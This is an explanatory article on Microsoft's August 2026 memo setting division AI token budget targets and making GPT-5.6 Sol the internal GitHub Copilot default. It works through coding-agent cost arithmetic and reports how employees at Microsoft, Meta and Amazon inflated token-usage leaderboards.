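# Microsoft's August 2026 limits on employee AI spending and its internal switch to GPT-5.6 Sol

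## The August 2026 memo and what it says

In early August 2026, Jay Parikh, an executive vice president at Microsoft, sent employees a memo about their spending on AI. He told them that heavy use of AI tools was not a goal in itself. He also made OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol the default model for Microsoft engineers using GitHub Copilot, the company's AI coding product. The memo linked to internal guidelines under which each Microsoft division had, as of July, an "AI token budget target". Microsoft has published neither document. Outsiders have a few quotations in the press, a short statement from a Microsoft spokesperson, and a lot of paraphrase, some of it contradictory.

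A token is the unit of text that AI companies use to measure and price the use of their models. It is roughly a short word or part of a longer one, so the memo's best-known sentence, "Tokenmaxxing is not what we are optimizing for", is about ten tokens long. A language model takes in tokens, such as the user's instructions and files, and produces more in reply. Outside customers pay a list price per million tokens. What Parikh calls "token spend" is therefore an amount of money, which depends on the number of tokens the work takes and the chosen model's price per token. An engineer can change either one without changing the other.

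A coding agent is an AI system that works on a programming task through many model calls, reading and editing files, running tests, and trying again when it finds errors. Earlier coding aids mostly completed the line a programmer was typing. TNW's *Microsoft tells employees to stop tokenmaxxing, sets division-level AI budgets* reports that companies' AI bills have tripled since late 2022, although the price per token has fallen by roughly 98 percent, because agents use so many more tokens per task. Microsoft's GitHub Copilot now runs agents too. It offers models from several companies and uses a default model unless the user picks another.

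Parikh is a former Meta executive whose hire Microsoft announced in October 2024. He reports directly to chief executive Satya Nadella, who put him in charge of CoreAI, a new engineering group, in January 2025. According to a news report from that month, mirrored by TechYes, the group absorbed essentially all of Microsoft's developer division, along with the heads of its AI platform and AI infrastructure work. TBPN Digest's *Microsoft bets on agents and platform platform platform to hold AI territory* (2025) put its size at more than 10,000 people. CoreAI includes GitHub, as well as Visual Studio and Visual Studio Code, the programs in which many developers write their code. It also makes Copilot, the tool in which Parikh asked engineers to watch their spending.

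The model he chose was less than a month old. According to IDM's *OpenAI Wins Back the Copilot Default*, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on July 9 in three versions (Sol, Terra and Luna), and Sol, the top tier, became available in GitHub Copilot the same day.

### The wording

TechRadar's *'Tokenmaxxing is not what we are optimizing for'* quotes the memo most fully in English. Parikh begins by writing that Microsoft is speeding up its use of GitHub Copilot and that "we all need to be aware of how we consume tokens". He then says that the goal is not tokenmaxxing but "maximizing outcomes that move the needle for our customers and our business".

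Tokenmaxxing means using as many AI tokens as possible, for status, for a usage metric or from habit, regardless of what the result is worth. *微软叫停Tokenmaxxing！预算卡死，超限自负* (听雨, 2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, explains that the word follows the pattern of "gymmaxxing" and "looksmaxxing". Parikh had little need to define it for his own readers, because Nadella had already called himself a tokenmaxxer in June and called the habit addictive, according to *Microsoft CEO admits AI tokenmaxxing is "addictive"* (Okemwa, 2026). A large bill is not proof of tokenmaxxing, since an engineer might spend $3,000 on tokens for a difficult and necessary migration. A colleague can be tokenmaxxing at $300 by setting agents to work on chores nobody wants in order to look busy on a chart.

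Parikh next announces that Microsoft is updating its internal guidance and will manage token spend "with the same discipline we apply to every other critical resource". In the quoted passages he does not name the other resources. Staff and server capacity would be natural candidates, since a large company hands both out by division and expects managers to account for them. The linked guidelines apply the same treatment to tokens. Besides the division targets, they tell employees that they can look up their own AI spending, and they mention that many engineers spend between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars a month. (How the targets work is the subject of a later section.)

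Parikh's stated reason for the new default is to "get greater value from our token investment". The Chinese technology site IT之家 summarized the report by CNBC, the American business news channel, in *微软要求开发人员优先使用OpenAI模型* (2026). Judging by that summary, Parikh also told engineers to start with GPT-5.6 Sol in GitHub Copilot and stay with it in the great majority of cases. CoreAI would revise the default as models and products changed.

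Several outlets call the new default the "cheaper" model, and 听雨 says Microsoft switched because Sol was cheaper. In the sentences that TechRadar and IT之家 quote, Parikh writes about value and never uses the word "cheaper". It is safest to treat the word as the reporters' own, especially since Sol was OpenAI's flagship, and flagship models are not usually called cheap. Later sections discuss the senses in which Sol could be cheaper.

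Parikh also tried to dispel the idea that Microsoft wanted its employees to use less AI. "We are not optimizing for fewer tokens," he wrote. "We are optimizing for more impact per token." He said he did not want to slow the company's progress toward becoming "AI-first".

Impact per token can rise even as total spending grows. Suppose a team closes 10 bug reports in one month with 100 million tokens, and 30 the next month with 200 million. Its output per token has risen by half, but if the model and its prices stay the same, its spending has doubled. The team has done well by the standard in Parikh's sentence, yet a manager who has to meet a spending target may have a problem. The published quotations include no rule for which measure takes priority when the two conflict, and no definition of "impact". Counts of closed bug reports, like token counts, are easy to produce and easy to inflate.

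### How the memo became public

404 Media broke the story on August 4. *Microsoft Tells Engineers ‘Tokenmaxxing Is Not What We Are Optimizing For’* emphasized the new limits on what engineers could spend and described Microsoft as one of the last major companies to introduce them. An anonymous Microsoft employee who shared the email with the site called the budgets "the ultimate admission" that Microsoft cannot afford to let its own staff use its AI products without limits, a remark TNW repeats. 听雨 relays a similar complaint from an employee, who asked what ordinary businesses were supposed to do if a company that hosts AI infrastructure had to worry about affording its own AI tools.

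The source's hostility is a reason to treat its opinions with caution, but less of a reason to doubt the quotations, which Microsoft did not dispute in either of its two reported replies to the press.

CNBC followed on August 5 with a different emphasis. WorldPing's *Microsoft AI exec tells developers to default to OpenAI's top model* reproduces CNBC's headline and its one-line summary, which says Microsoft is using its intellectual property rights with OpenAI. IT之家 gave more detail the next day. It reported that Microsoft wanted its staff to favour technology it had rights to through its early investment in OpenAI, even though Microsoft had built its own coding models and offered cloud customers more than 11,000 models, including Anthropic's. IT之家 does not put this motive in quotation marks. It appears to be CNBC's explanation of the memo and is plausible, but nobody has shown that Parikh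 gave it in the memo.

The "email" obtained by 404 Media and the "internal memo" obtained by CNBC are almost certainly the same document. Both came from Parikh, and both contain the phrase about getting greater value from the company's token investment and a promise to adjust as models and products evolve. In IT之家's version of the phrase, the greater value comes from moving more of Microsoft's internal workload to OpenAI's models. CNBC said Parikh had sent the memo that week, and 404 Media's story came out on a Tuesday, so he probably sent it on August 3 or 4.

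CNBC obtained the only substantive public response from Microsoft. A spokesperson told the channel that Microsoft regularly updates the default models in its internal tools to balance performance against efficient use of resources. GPT-5.6 Sol is the default when Microsoft uses GitHub Copilot internally, but the company still offers a range of models, and engineers can switch at any time. The response doesn't contradict the memo, but its tone is milder because it stresses that engineers are free to switch, whereas Parikh asked them to use Sol nearly always. The spokesperson's reply, as IT之家 gives it, does not mention budgets.

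ITPro's *Microsoft has joined the growing list of companies cracking down on ‘tokenmaxxing’* reports that Microsoft declined to comment when later asked whether 404 Media's account was true. Microsoft has confirmed the default model on the record, but the evidence for the budget targets is the leaked guidelines.

ITPro's article also contains a misprint, quoting Parikh as writing that tokenmaxxing "is now what we are optimizing for". He wrote "not", so the error reverses the policy's meaning. 404 Media's headline has "not", as do TechRadar's first article and its follow-up three weeks later, *Microsoft cracks down on employee AI use after one worker spent $28,000*. The next sentence of the memo makes no sense with "now".

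### Where the reports disagree

Reports differ on who received the memo, and no outlet has printed its address line. *Microsoft Directs Internal Developers to Prioritize OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Model*, an item from the aggregator 0dev, says Microsoft instructed the CoreAI engineering team. DoNews' *微软限制内部AI Token用量，整治‘tokenmaxxing’行为*, which carries a notice that an AI model generated it, says Parikh wrote to all staff. Neither is good evidence. 0dev's version looks like a hasty reading of the CNBC story, since IT之家's summary describes CoreAI and its products immediately before it gives the instruction to "employees". The better reports are less specific. TechRadar and IT之家 say "employees", CNBC's headline says "developers", and 404 Media's says "engineers".

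The memo may have gone to people outside CoreAI. It says CoreAI would make any future changes to the default, whereas the head of CoreAI would more naturally write "we" to his own group, though a reporter or translator may have supplied the name. The guidelines he linked also deal with Microsoft's divisions in general. A mailing to engineers across the company seems to fit this evidence best. A mailing to all of Microsoft's more than 223,000 employees would also fit, but a great many of them never open GitHub Copilot. Although the recipients remain uncertain, the policy's reach does not depend on who received the memo, because the spokesperson described the default as applying to Microsoft's internal use of Copilot, without restricting it to one group.

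The guidelines, as quoted by TechRadar and other outlets, refer to an "AI token budget target" and add that there is "no target spend value being shared at this time". Employees therefore knew that their division had a target but not what the figure was. Some coverage described the budgets as stricter than that. 404 Media wrote of "budget limits", while TNW used "targets" in one paragraph, "spending cap" in the next, and finally wrote that every division had "a ceiling". 听雨's headline used the strongest wording, saying that budgets are locked and that anyone who overspends bears the consequences.

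"Target" is the right word, and "cap" is a reporter's interpretation. Uber adopted an actual cap of $1,500 a month for each employee, according to Bloomberg reporting that ITPro cites. No report on the Microsoft guidelines describes a comparable figure, or a point at which Copilot stops working for an engineer whose division has overspent. Despite its severe headline, 听雨 reports that Microsoft might impose further restrictions depending on what its monitoring showed. Microsoft would have less reason to leave further restrictions for later if it had already set a hard limit. Still, a target that managers enforce can feel much like a limit to their employees, and the published excerpts don't show how firmly anyone meant to enforce this one.

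Finally, the reports disagree about how much of Microsoft's AI use the switch covers. TNW calls Sol's predecessor the "default internal AI model", TechRadar says the new model is the default "for internal use", and Edison's *One Microsoft Employee Spent $28,000 on AI in 28 Days* describes the change as companywide. Taken literally, these descriptions would include tools such as an accountant's spreadsheet assistant. A Microsoft spokesperson gave CNBC a narrower description, saying that the default applies to internal use of GitHub Copilot. That statement is better evidence because it comes from the company and names the product, which IT之家's account of Parikh's instruction also names. Parikh argued more broadly for giving more internal work to OpenAI's models, which may signal where he would like the company to go, but the change he announced applied only to GitHub Copilot.

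Some of the confusion may come from Microsoft's use of the name Copilot for several products. Microsoft 365 Copilot is a separate product, the assistant inside Word, Excel and other office programs. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6 is now the preferred model in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) announced a change of model there on July 9. That decision concerned software for Microsoft's customers and came almost four weeks before Parikh's memo. The memo's default applies to fewer kinds of work, but it covers much of what programmers do. TNW reports that in May Microsoft had cancelled most licences for Claude Code, Anthropic's rival coding agent, in its Experiences and Devices group, and had told the engineers there to move to the command-line version of GitHub Copilot by the end of June.

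## How one engineer's AI use comes to cost thousands of dollars a month

Microsoft's guidelines give a range of a few hundred to a few thousand dollars a month. Most of that money goes on sending the model the same material again and again. The engineer's own typing accounts for little of it. At $5 per million tokens, a model could read all of *War and Peace* for about $4, and no engineer types nearly that much.

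### The price of one call

Each time a coding agent calls a model, the provider counts the tokens in the prompt and the reply and applies three prices. New input has a standard price, input that the provider has recently processed and kept in a cache is much cheaper, and output is the most expensive:

Cost of a call = (new input × input price) + (cached input × cached price) + (output × output price)

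The examples below use illustrative prices of $5 per million tokens for new input, $0.50 for cached input and $30 for output. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) gives these as the list prices for GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model. A later section covers the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol. Output includes the reasoning tokens a model generates while working on a problem, even when the user never sees them.

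The cached price is low because the provider has less to compute. To process a prompt, a model calculates intermediate results for every token. Prompt caching stores those results so that a later call beginning with exactly the same text can reuse them. Reuse stops at the first difference, so after a change near the top of the prompt, the model has to recompute everything that follows. According to OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026), the company's agent software therefore adds new material only at the end.

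Some providers also charge extra for writing to the cache. Zhu and colleagues list cache writes at $6.25 per million tokens on Anthropic's Opus models, compared with $5 for ordinary input.

Because several prices apply, using fewer tokens does not always lower the bill. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) cites a case from *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (2026). Removing 38.4 percent of the tokens in tool output raised the cost by 6.8 percent, because the agent took extra turns to recover the missing information.

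### Why agents cost more than chat

A model retains nothing between calls, so the agent has to resend the whole history each time. If an engineer asks an agent to fix a failing test, the first call contains the agent's standing instructions, descriptions of its tools and the engineer's request. The model replies with an instruction to open a file. The agent opens it, adds the contents to the history and sends everything back. By the fortieth call, the prompt includes the history from the first 39.

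If a session starts with S tokens of context, grows by g tokens per call and lasts n calls, then:

Total input = nS + gn(n − 1)/2

In a long session the second term dominates, and it rises roughly with the square of the number of calls. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the growth of input as exponential, but in this model it is only quadratic.

Chatbots resend their history too, but a person has to type every message, which limits the number of calls, and the messages tend to be short. An agent adds whole files and test logs to the history and makes its next call without waiting for a person. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed a sample of GitHub Copilot's agent traffic in the United States from the first week of June 2026. Agents initiated 87 percent of the calls. The median prompt had 68,000 tokens, compared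 with 750 in an earlier study of ordinary text requests.

### A worked session

A hypothetical session of 40 calls starts with 20,000 tokens of context. Each call adds 3,000 tokens, of which 800 are the model's output and 2,200 are material such as file contents and test results, so the last prompt is 137,000 tokens long. The 40 prompts total 3.14 million tokens, while the model writes only 32,000.

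Without caching, the input costs $15.70 and the output $0.96, for a total of $16.66.

With caching, only 137,000 input tokens are new: the original 20,000, plus 3,000 for each of the 39 later calls. They cost $0.69. The other 3,003,000 input tokens come from the cache and cost $1.50. Output still costs $0.96, so the session comes to $3.15. (This counts each reply as new input when the agent first sends it back, which is mostly how GPT-5.5 worked in Zhu and colleagues' data. If the provider cached replies as it generated them, the total would be $3.01.)

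An engineer who runs five such sessions every working day runs about 105 a month, which costs about $1,750 without caching or $330 with it. Both figures fall within the range in Microsoft's guidelines, but the lower one is more realistic because the major coding agents all rely on caching. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) describes a company case in which 99.3 percent of the input to Anthropic's Opus came from the cache and caching cut the cost by 88.6 percent, compared with 81 percent in the worked session.

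The session itself is close to Copilot's average. Liu and colleagues report a mean of 40.6 calls per session, and their means for turns and prompt tokens imply about 3.6 million input tokens. (I.e., slightly more than in the example. The paper's grand totals are less useful, as its abstract gives 95 trillion tokens and its table of the dataset about 45 trillion.)

A typical session costs much less than the average one, however, so an engineer who estimates the monthly bill from a typical session will badly underestimate it. The median Copilot session had 15 calls, which would bring the example down to 95 cents. Zhu and colleagues found an even wider gap when they priced about 4,300 of their own sessions with Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The median session cost $0.61 and the mean $9.70, while the most expensive 1 percent cost $178 or more.

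The assumption of 105 sessions is the weaker one. Half of the Copilot users in Liu and colleagues' sample ran no more than two sessions that week, and the 90th percentile was eight, compared with 25 in the example. Many of those users presumably don't program for Microsoft full time. Still, some large bills probably come from a few enormous sessions rather than many average ones. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) reports that two Claude Code sessions, spread over eight days of research, read 1.6 billion tokens from the cache. At $0.50 per million tokens, the re-reading alone would have cost about $806, although the researchers had a subscription rather than paying by the token.

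### What makes the bill larger

The table changes one thing at a time in the worked session, with caching on unless the row says otherwise.

| Version of the session | Cost per session | Cost of 105 a month |
|---|---|---|
| As above | $3.15 | $330 |
| No caching | $16.66 | $1,749 |
| 80 calls instead of 40 | $8.62 | $905 |
| 100,000 tokens of context at the start | $5.11 | $536 |
| Three times as much output, all kept in the history | $5.97 | $627 |
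| Cache lost four times, once every eight calls | $4.53 | $476 |
| Three agents at once, each running the full session | $9.44 | $991 |

Together, these changes easily push a cached bill into the thousands, though none does so by itself. An engineer who runs three agents in parallel, each with 80 calls and 100,000 tokens of starting context, would spend about $3,800 a month.

Parallel agents can raise spending because they let an engineer keep the model working during pauses. In Zhu and colleagues' sessions, people's pauses for reading, thinking or being elsewhere took up 92 percent of the elapsed time, so an engineer with one agent leaves the model idle for most of the day. Using several agents doesn't in itself make a job more expensive. If four agents could split the original job into ten calls each, they would finish it for $2.48, less than one agent would cost, because none of them would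 build up a long history.

Long sessions are costly even when the model writes no more per turn. In the sessions behind *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026), the average amount read from the cache grew from 70,000 tokens per turn in the first tenth of a session to 372,000 in the last, while output per turn barely changed. Starting a new session for a new task avoids this buildup. Agents can also compact the history by replacing older messages with a summary. Liu and colleagues found that compaction typically removed 73 percent of the prompt, but it also made much of the cache unusable because the new prompt no longer began with the same text. Only 7.8 percent of sessions reached compaction, but they accounted for 44 percent of all tokens.

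The cache also expires if the engineer takes too long to reply. In the Copilot data, most of it usually remained after two minutes and almost none after ten. *TokTier* (2026) calculates a slower decline from Zhu and colleagues' data, with the cached share of a prompt falling from 96 percent after pauses of less than a minute to 17 percent after more than an hour. A coffee break late in the example session would add about 60 cents to the next call. Zhu and colleagues estimate that keeping the cache through every human pause would have saved at most 12.8 percent of their total, so pauses are not the main cost. Switching models makes most of the cache unusable immediately, because one model cannot use another's stored results. After a switch, only 8 percent of the next Copilot prompt came from the cache.

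Reasoning is harder for outsiders to price. If the agent discards the extra reasoning after each call, tripling the output brings the session's cost to $5.07 instead of the $5.97 in the table. The published Copilot figures exclude reasoning, so their median of 247 output tokens per call understates the output a customer would pay for.

Failures also add to the cost. About 9 percent of turns in the Copilot data fell into a pattern of repeated errors and retries, with a median of 36 calls, each carrying more than 80,000 tokens. An engineer can't easily predict these costs. When Bai and colleagues ran the same agent on the same problem four times, the most expensive run cost about twice as much as the cheapest on average, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. When they asked models to predict their own token use, the predictions correlated only weakly to moderately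 with actual use and were systematically too low.

### "1,000 times more tokens"

People discussing these bills often claim that agents use 1,000 times more tokens than chat. The figure comes from the abstract of an April 2026 paper by Bai and colleagues, who had eight models work on 500 real software issues from SWE-bench Verified, a standard test set. The agents used about 3,500 times as many tokens as were used for single-round reasoning problems about code, and about 1,200 times as many as for multi-round chats about code. The abstract rounds both down to 1,000.

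The ratio therefore compares different jobs. Answering a self-contained question about code is much less work than finding and repairing a fault in a large project, so the ratio does not measure how much an agent wastes on a task that a chatbot could have done. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) repeats the ratio but describes the baseline as "single-turn reasoning or chat workloads", without making clear that the chats had several rounds and were about code.

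The ratio also compares tokens, not dollars. A chat with 2,500 tokens of new input and 700 of output costs about 3 cents at the illustrative prices. The worked session uses 990 times as many tokens but costs only 94 times as much, because nearly all of its tokens are cheap cached input. Differences can be smaller within a single product. Liu and colleagues' heaviest group of Copilot users consumed 1.1 million tokens per turn, about 50 times as many as those who only chatted.

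### Cheaper tokens, larger bills

According to TNW, the price per token has fallen 98 percent since late 2022, while companies' bills have tripled. This implies that companies now use about 150 times as many tokens. A company could increase its token use that much without hiring anyone if a few hundred of its engineers moved from occasional chat to daily agent sessions.

The 98 percent figure is also a poor guide to what engineers pay, because they rarely stay with old models. Bai and colleagues list GPT-5 at $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Zhu and colleagues list GPT-5.4 at $2.50 and $15, and GPT-5.5 at $5 and $30. The worked session would have cost 87 cents at GPT-5's prices, so the price of an identical session would have more than tripled for an engineer who always used the newest of these models. Tokens of a given quality did get cheaper. OpenAI says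 GPT-5.6 Terra, the middle model in its current family, performs as well as GPT-5.5 on intelligence benchmarks at half the price, but engineers get that saving only if they accept the older model's level of performance.

New models may also use more tokens. Agarwal and colleagues followed 404 engineers at the software company JetBrains for five weeks in the summer of 2026. A new frontier model arrived during that period and accounted for 45 percent of all token use within two weeks. In weeks when engineers used the newer model, they used about 45 percent more tokens for the same number of commits (saved code changes). The model itself may not have caused the increase, since engineers may have saved it for harder work, but the company had more tokens to pay for either way. An engineer at the 90th percentile used 71 times as many tokens as one at the 10th, so a division's total can depend heavily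 on a small group.

Forecasters expect the pattern to continue. The research firm Gartner predicts that running a very large model will cost AI companies nearly 90 percent less in 2030 than in 2025, according to *Microsoft reports are exposing AI’s real cost problem* (Angelo, 2026). Goldman Sachs expects agents to drive a 24-fold rise in token use by 2030. Together, these changes would make total costs about 2.4 times as high. This is a crude estimate, since the forecasts measure different things and Gartner doubts that providers will pass on all of their savings. Gartner also forecasts that AI coding could cost more than the average developer's salary by 2028, according to *Beyond Code Generation* (2026), which would be far more than the $3,800 cited above for one engineer.

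404 Media's *Companies Are Throttling Employees’ AI Use Because It’s Too Expensive* reports, from leaked material, that AI spending at one company tripled to more than $15 million a month. Axios' *AI sticker shock hits corporate America* cites a consultant who said a client spent half a billion dollars in one month after failing to limit employees' use of Claude. At $3,000 per person, that would take more than 160,000 heavy users. The claim is hard to believe without the client's name or some account of what all those agents were doing.

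## How Microsoft encouraged heavy AI use before it restrained it

By June 2026, Microsoft had spent about a year giving its staff reasons to look like heavy users of AI. An engineer there admitted that spring to having agents build features that nobody intended to ship. In June, Nadella said the company had "a lot" of tokenmaxxing, the practice of using AI just to raise one's usage figures.

### From "no longer optional" to a ranking

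In June 2025, Business Insider reported on an email to managers from Julia Liuson, president of Microsoft's developer division. She wrote that using AI was "no longer optional" and was "core to every role and every level", according to HR Grapevine's *‘AI is no longer optional,’ Microsoft President tells managers* (2025). She told managers to include it in their "holistic reflections" on an employee's performance. Carey (2025), in *Microsoft Reportedly Moves to Link Employee Reviews With AI Usage*, read the email as a sign that Microsoft now expected its staff to have basic fluency with AI.

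Accounts of the email differ on what managers had to assess. Carey writes that it was how effectively people used AI, while Davis (2025), in *‘No Longer Optional’*, writes that it was how much time they spent using it. An employee can easily spend more time using AI without using it more effectively. Liuson's word "holistic" suggests an overall judgement more than a count of hours. But Davis also reports that Microsoft was considering formal metrics, so employees had reason to expect that it would eventually measure their AI use.

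The developer division had belonged to Parikh's CoreAI group since January 2025. The same group therefore told managers that AI use was compulsory and, about 13 months later, told engineers that heavy use wasn't the goal. A company can want everyone to use a tool and still object to waste, but an employee who has to show some use and doesn't know how much is enough will tend to use more than necessary.

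Since January 2026, Microsoft has also had an internal dashboard that shows which individuals use the most tokens. Gergely Orosz, in *The Pulse* (2026), part of his newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, reports that it was meant to encourage experiments with language models. Some "distinguished" engineers, who are very senior and had generally written little code, ranked in the top five company-wide. Vice presidents who spent most of the day in meetings ranked in the top 10 and top 20. Perhaps agents had let these people program again after years of managing. They may also have enjoyed playing with the tools, and nobody was inclined to question their bills.

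One Microsoft software engineer told Orosz about deliberately inflating the figures, and listed three methods:

- asking an AI questions that the internal documentation already answered, which took ten times as long
- having it prototype a feature the engineer had no intention of working on, prompting it a few more times, and throwing the result away
- always using the agent, even for work the engineer could do much faster by hand

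This engineer, who was fairly new and worried about job security, was afraid of appearing near the bottom of Microsoft's dashboards but had no interest in reaching the top of the ranking. The dashboards also tracked general AI use and the share of code that AI had written. A single anonymous account can't show how common this was. Nadella's "a lot" is better evidence, though he gave no figure.

### Goodhart's law

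*'That doesn't sound very healthy'* (Roytburg, 2026) applies Goodhart's law to tokenmaxxing. The law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about monetary policy, is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Before a company ranks its engineers by token use, a high count is decent evidence that someone is giving real work to agents, because there are few other reasons to have one. The ranking gives engineers another reason to raise the count, and they can do that without giving agents more real work.

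Suppose an engineer has two faults to fix, and each takes an agent 40 calls. The prices and the growth of the history are the same as in the previous section's worked session.

| What the engineer does | Input tokens | Cost with caching | Faults fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has an agent prototype an unwanted feature for 80 calls | 11.1 million | $8.62 | 0 |
| Fixes both faults in one 80-call session | 11.1 million | $8.62 | 2 |
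| Fixes each fault in its own 40-call session | 6.3 million | $6.29 | 2 |
| Splits each fault among four agents, ten calls each | 2.7 million | $4.95 | 2 |
| Fixes both faults by hand | 0 | $0 | 2 |

A manager looking at a leaderboard sees only the token counts. The engineer with the useless prototype ties for first place with one who fixed both faults without starting a new session in between, which alone adds 76 percent to the count. The engineer who split the work to use the fewest tokens ranks below all the other agent users, and the one who fixed everything by hand appears to be resisting AI.

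A manager could tell these engineers apart by reading their sessions. Meta employees told Orosz that the throwaway work at the top of their company's ranking was obvious to anyone who opened the prompts. But few managers have time to read the 10,000 calls a week that ten engineers would produce if each ran five 40-call sessions a day. Even a careful reader would struggle to detect the Microsoft engineer's third method, using agents for everything, including jobs that are quicker by hand, because someone sincerely trying to find out what agents can do would do the same.

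Orosz compares token counts to lines of code, which companies once used to measure programmers' productivity. Programmers could raise their line counts by writing boilerplate, and the best programmers often solved problems with very little code.

Removing the ranking doesn't necessarily remove the problem. Orosz reports that a desktop widget at the software company Salesforce showed engineers their own spending and the minimum the company expected, which at one point was $100 for Claude Code and $70 for Cursor, another coding tool. Engineers could also look up what any colleague had spent. Many worked out the average and used enough tokens to spend slightly more than that. If most people do this, the average keeps rising even though nobody is trying to spend the most.

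### The rankings at Meta and Amazon

A Meta employee built a dashboard called "Claudeonomics", after Anthropic's Claude, on the company's intranet. It tracked more than 85,000 employees, listed the top 250 and gave out titles such as "Token Legend" and "Cache Wizard", according to *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026). Neither chief executive Mark Zuckerberg nor chief technology officer Andrew Bosworth made the list, whereas vice presidents were near the top at Microsoft.

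The dashboard recorded more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. That is about 700 million per Meta employee, or about 220 of the worked sessions each. Orosz estimates that this would have cost $900 million at Anthropic's public prices, and perhaps more than $100 million after discounts. His first figure implies an average of $15 per million tokens, which is hard to believe if Meta's agents read most of their input from a cache. At the worked session's average of about $1 per million, Meta's month would have cost roughly $60 million. Munis's estimate of $1.4 million for the top user's 281 billion tokens has a similar weakness, because it prices every token at $5 per million. At the cached price of 50 cents per million, the same tokens would cost about $140,000.

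Some of this use was worthless. Meta employees left agents running for hours to increase their totals, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard*. Shopifreaks' *Meta’s Claudeonomics AI token leaderboard was taken down* (2026) mentions reports of agents making meaningless code changes and of employees using transcription bots to raise their figures. A developer also told Orosz that careless AI-generated code seemed to have caused some outages.

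Claudeonomics disappeared in April, two days after the technology publication The Information wrote about it. Orosz says Meta shut it down after a backlash on social media, and suggests that the company may have noticed the waste. Meta told Fortune that the employee had taken it down without being asked. That may well be true, since the news coverage alone could have prompted the employee to do so. According to the closing notice, the reason was that someone had shared the dashboard's data outside Meta. Meta continued to measure software engineers' token use on a separate, official dashboard.

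Amazon's "KiroRank" scored employees on their use of AI tools, including the company's coding assistant, Kiro, and gave them badges. It too was built by employees. On May 12 the Financial Times reported that some staff were running Amazon's internal AI tool on trivial tasks to climb the ranking. Amazon shut KiroRank down on May 29, according to *‘We may be flying blind’* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

Amazon said in its internal announcement that the dashboard had achieved its goal of making employees aware of what AI could do. Several employees told 404 Media they suspected the company had shut it down because the ranking was easy to cheat and encouraged expensive waste. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president at Amazon, largely supported their suspicions. He told staff that people had created the tool with "good intentions" but that it had pushed up costs, according to HCAMag's *Amazon shuts down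 AI leaderboard after 'tokenmaxxing'*. "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI," he said.

One Amazon employee started gaming KiroRank after hearing in a performance review that they didn't use AI enough. They automated prompts unrelated to their job and called this "the most fun I've had at work", according to Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* (2026). Amazon says it does not judge performance by AI use and tracks tokens only to understand cost and efficiency. A single manager could have departed from that policy, but other Amazon employees told the Financial Times that they worried about managers watching their figures, a worry the engineer at Microsoft also had. Employees who believe that somebody is judging their token count have a reason to inflate it, whatever the official policy is.

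Amazon also aimed for more than 80 percent of its developers to use AI every week. This goal is harder to inflate because extra prompts don't count towards it, although a developer can still meet it with one pointless prompt. To judge success, the company adopted "normalised deployments", a measure that HCAMag describes as tracking engineers who regularly use AI to write useful code. This is closer to what Amazon wants, but someone still has to decide which code is useful.

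### The case for encouraging use

Companies had a sensible reason to push employees to use AI. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that people are rigid in how they work and that most won't try something new without an incentive. The first hours with a coding agent can easily be slower than working by hand, so an engineer under deadline has little reason to persist. An employer benefits from the skill for years and can afford to pay for some failed experiments. But Luria also thought it was unhealthy to tell people they would succeed by using more of a resource, since "of course they'll use it more".

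Shopify, the online-shopping software company, is the best example of this working. Orosz says that in 2025, when many developers were still only trying out AI tools, Shopify built the first token leaderboard he knows of. Its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, publicly celebrated the heaviest users but also asked them what they were doing with the tokens, which made it embarrassing to game the leaderboard. Shopify later renamed it a "usage dashboard" so that people would stop competing. Thawar learned more from looking at whose tokens were the most expensive on average, because those developers were often doing work with some depth.

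The argument that people learn by using AI applies mainly to those who have barely started, but a leaderboard rewards people who already use agents constantly and have less to learn from another session. The argument probably made more sense in 2025, when Liuson wrote to her managers, than in the spring of 2026, when most of Microsoft's engineers would have had many months to experiment.

Some executives thought heavy use paid for itself at any level. Bosworth said Meta's best engineer spent the equivalent of a salary on tokens and was "5x to 10x more productive", and that there should be no limit. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer earning $500,000 a year used less than $250,000 worth of tokens. Huang sells the chips that process the tokens, which is a reason to discount his view. Bosworth has a weaker interest of that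 kind, but the best engineer in a very large company may not be typical.

A long-serving Meta engineer offered Orosz another explanation. The engineer believed the leaderboard's real purpose was to collect records of engineers working with agents, "even if no one said it out loud". These records include the requests, attempts and corrections from each session, which a company could use to train its next coding model. The theory is an informed guess. It could also apply to Microsoft, which builds its own models, but there is no comparable testimony from its staff. Goodhart's law would be a problem here too. If engineers ask for features they don't want, they have no reason to correct the agent's mistakes, and the records become much less useful for training.

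### Nadella's remarks in June 2026

Orosz predicted in April that tokenmaxxing would be short-lived because it was so wasteful. Within two months, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, criticized it in an interview with *Hard Fork*, the New York Times technology podcast, at a live event in San Francisco. *Satya Nadella on Microsoft's OpenAI Deal, Xbox's Reset and the A.I. Economy* (2026) dates the interview to June 12.

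Nadella admitted that he was a tokenmaxxer himself and found it addictive, but said that once the novelty wore off, people had to step back and ask what they were trying to create. Windows Central's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says AI tokenmaxxing is costly* quotes his advice: "Don't use frontier models for non-frontier problems." (A frontier model is one of the most capable, and usually most expensive, available.) He recommended Copilot's auto mode, which picks a model to suit the task. He did not announce any limit on employees' AI use.

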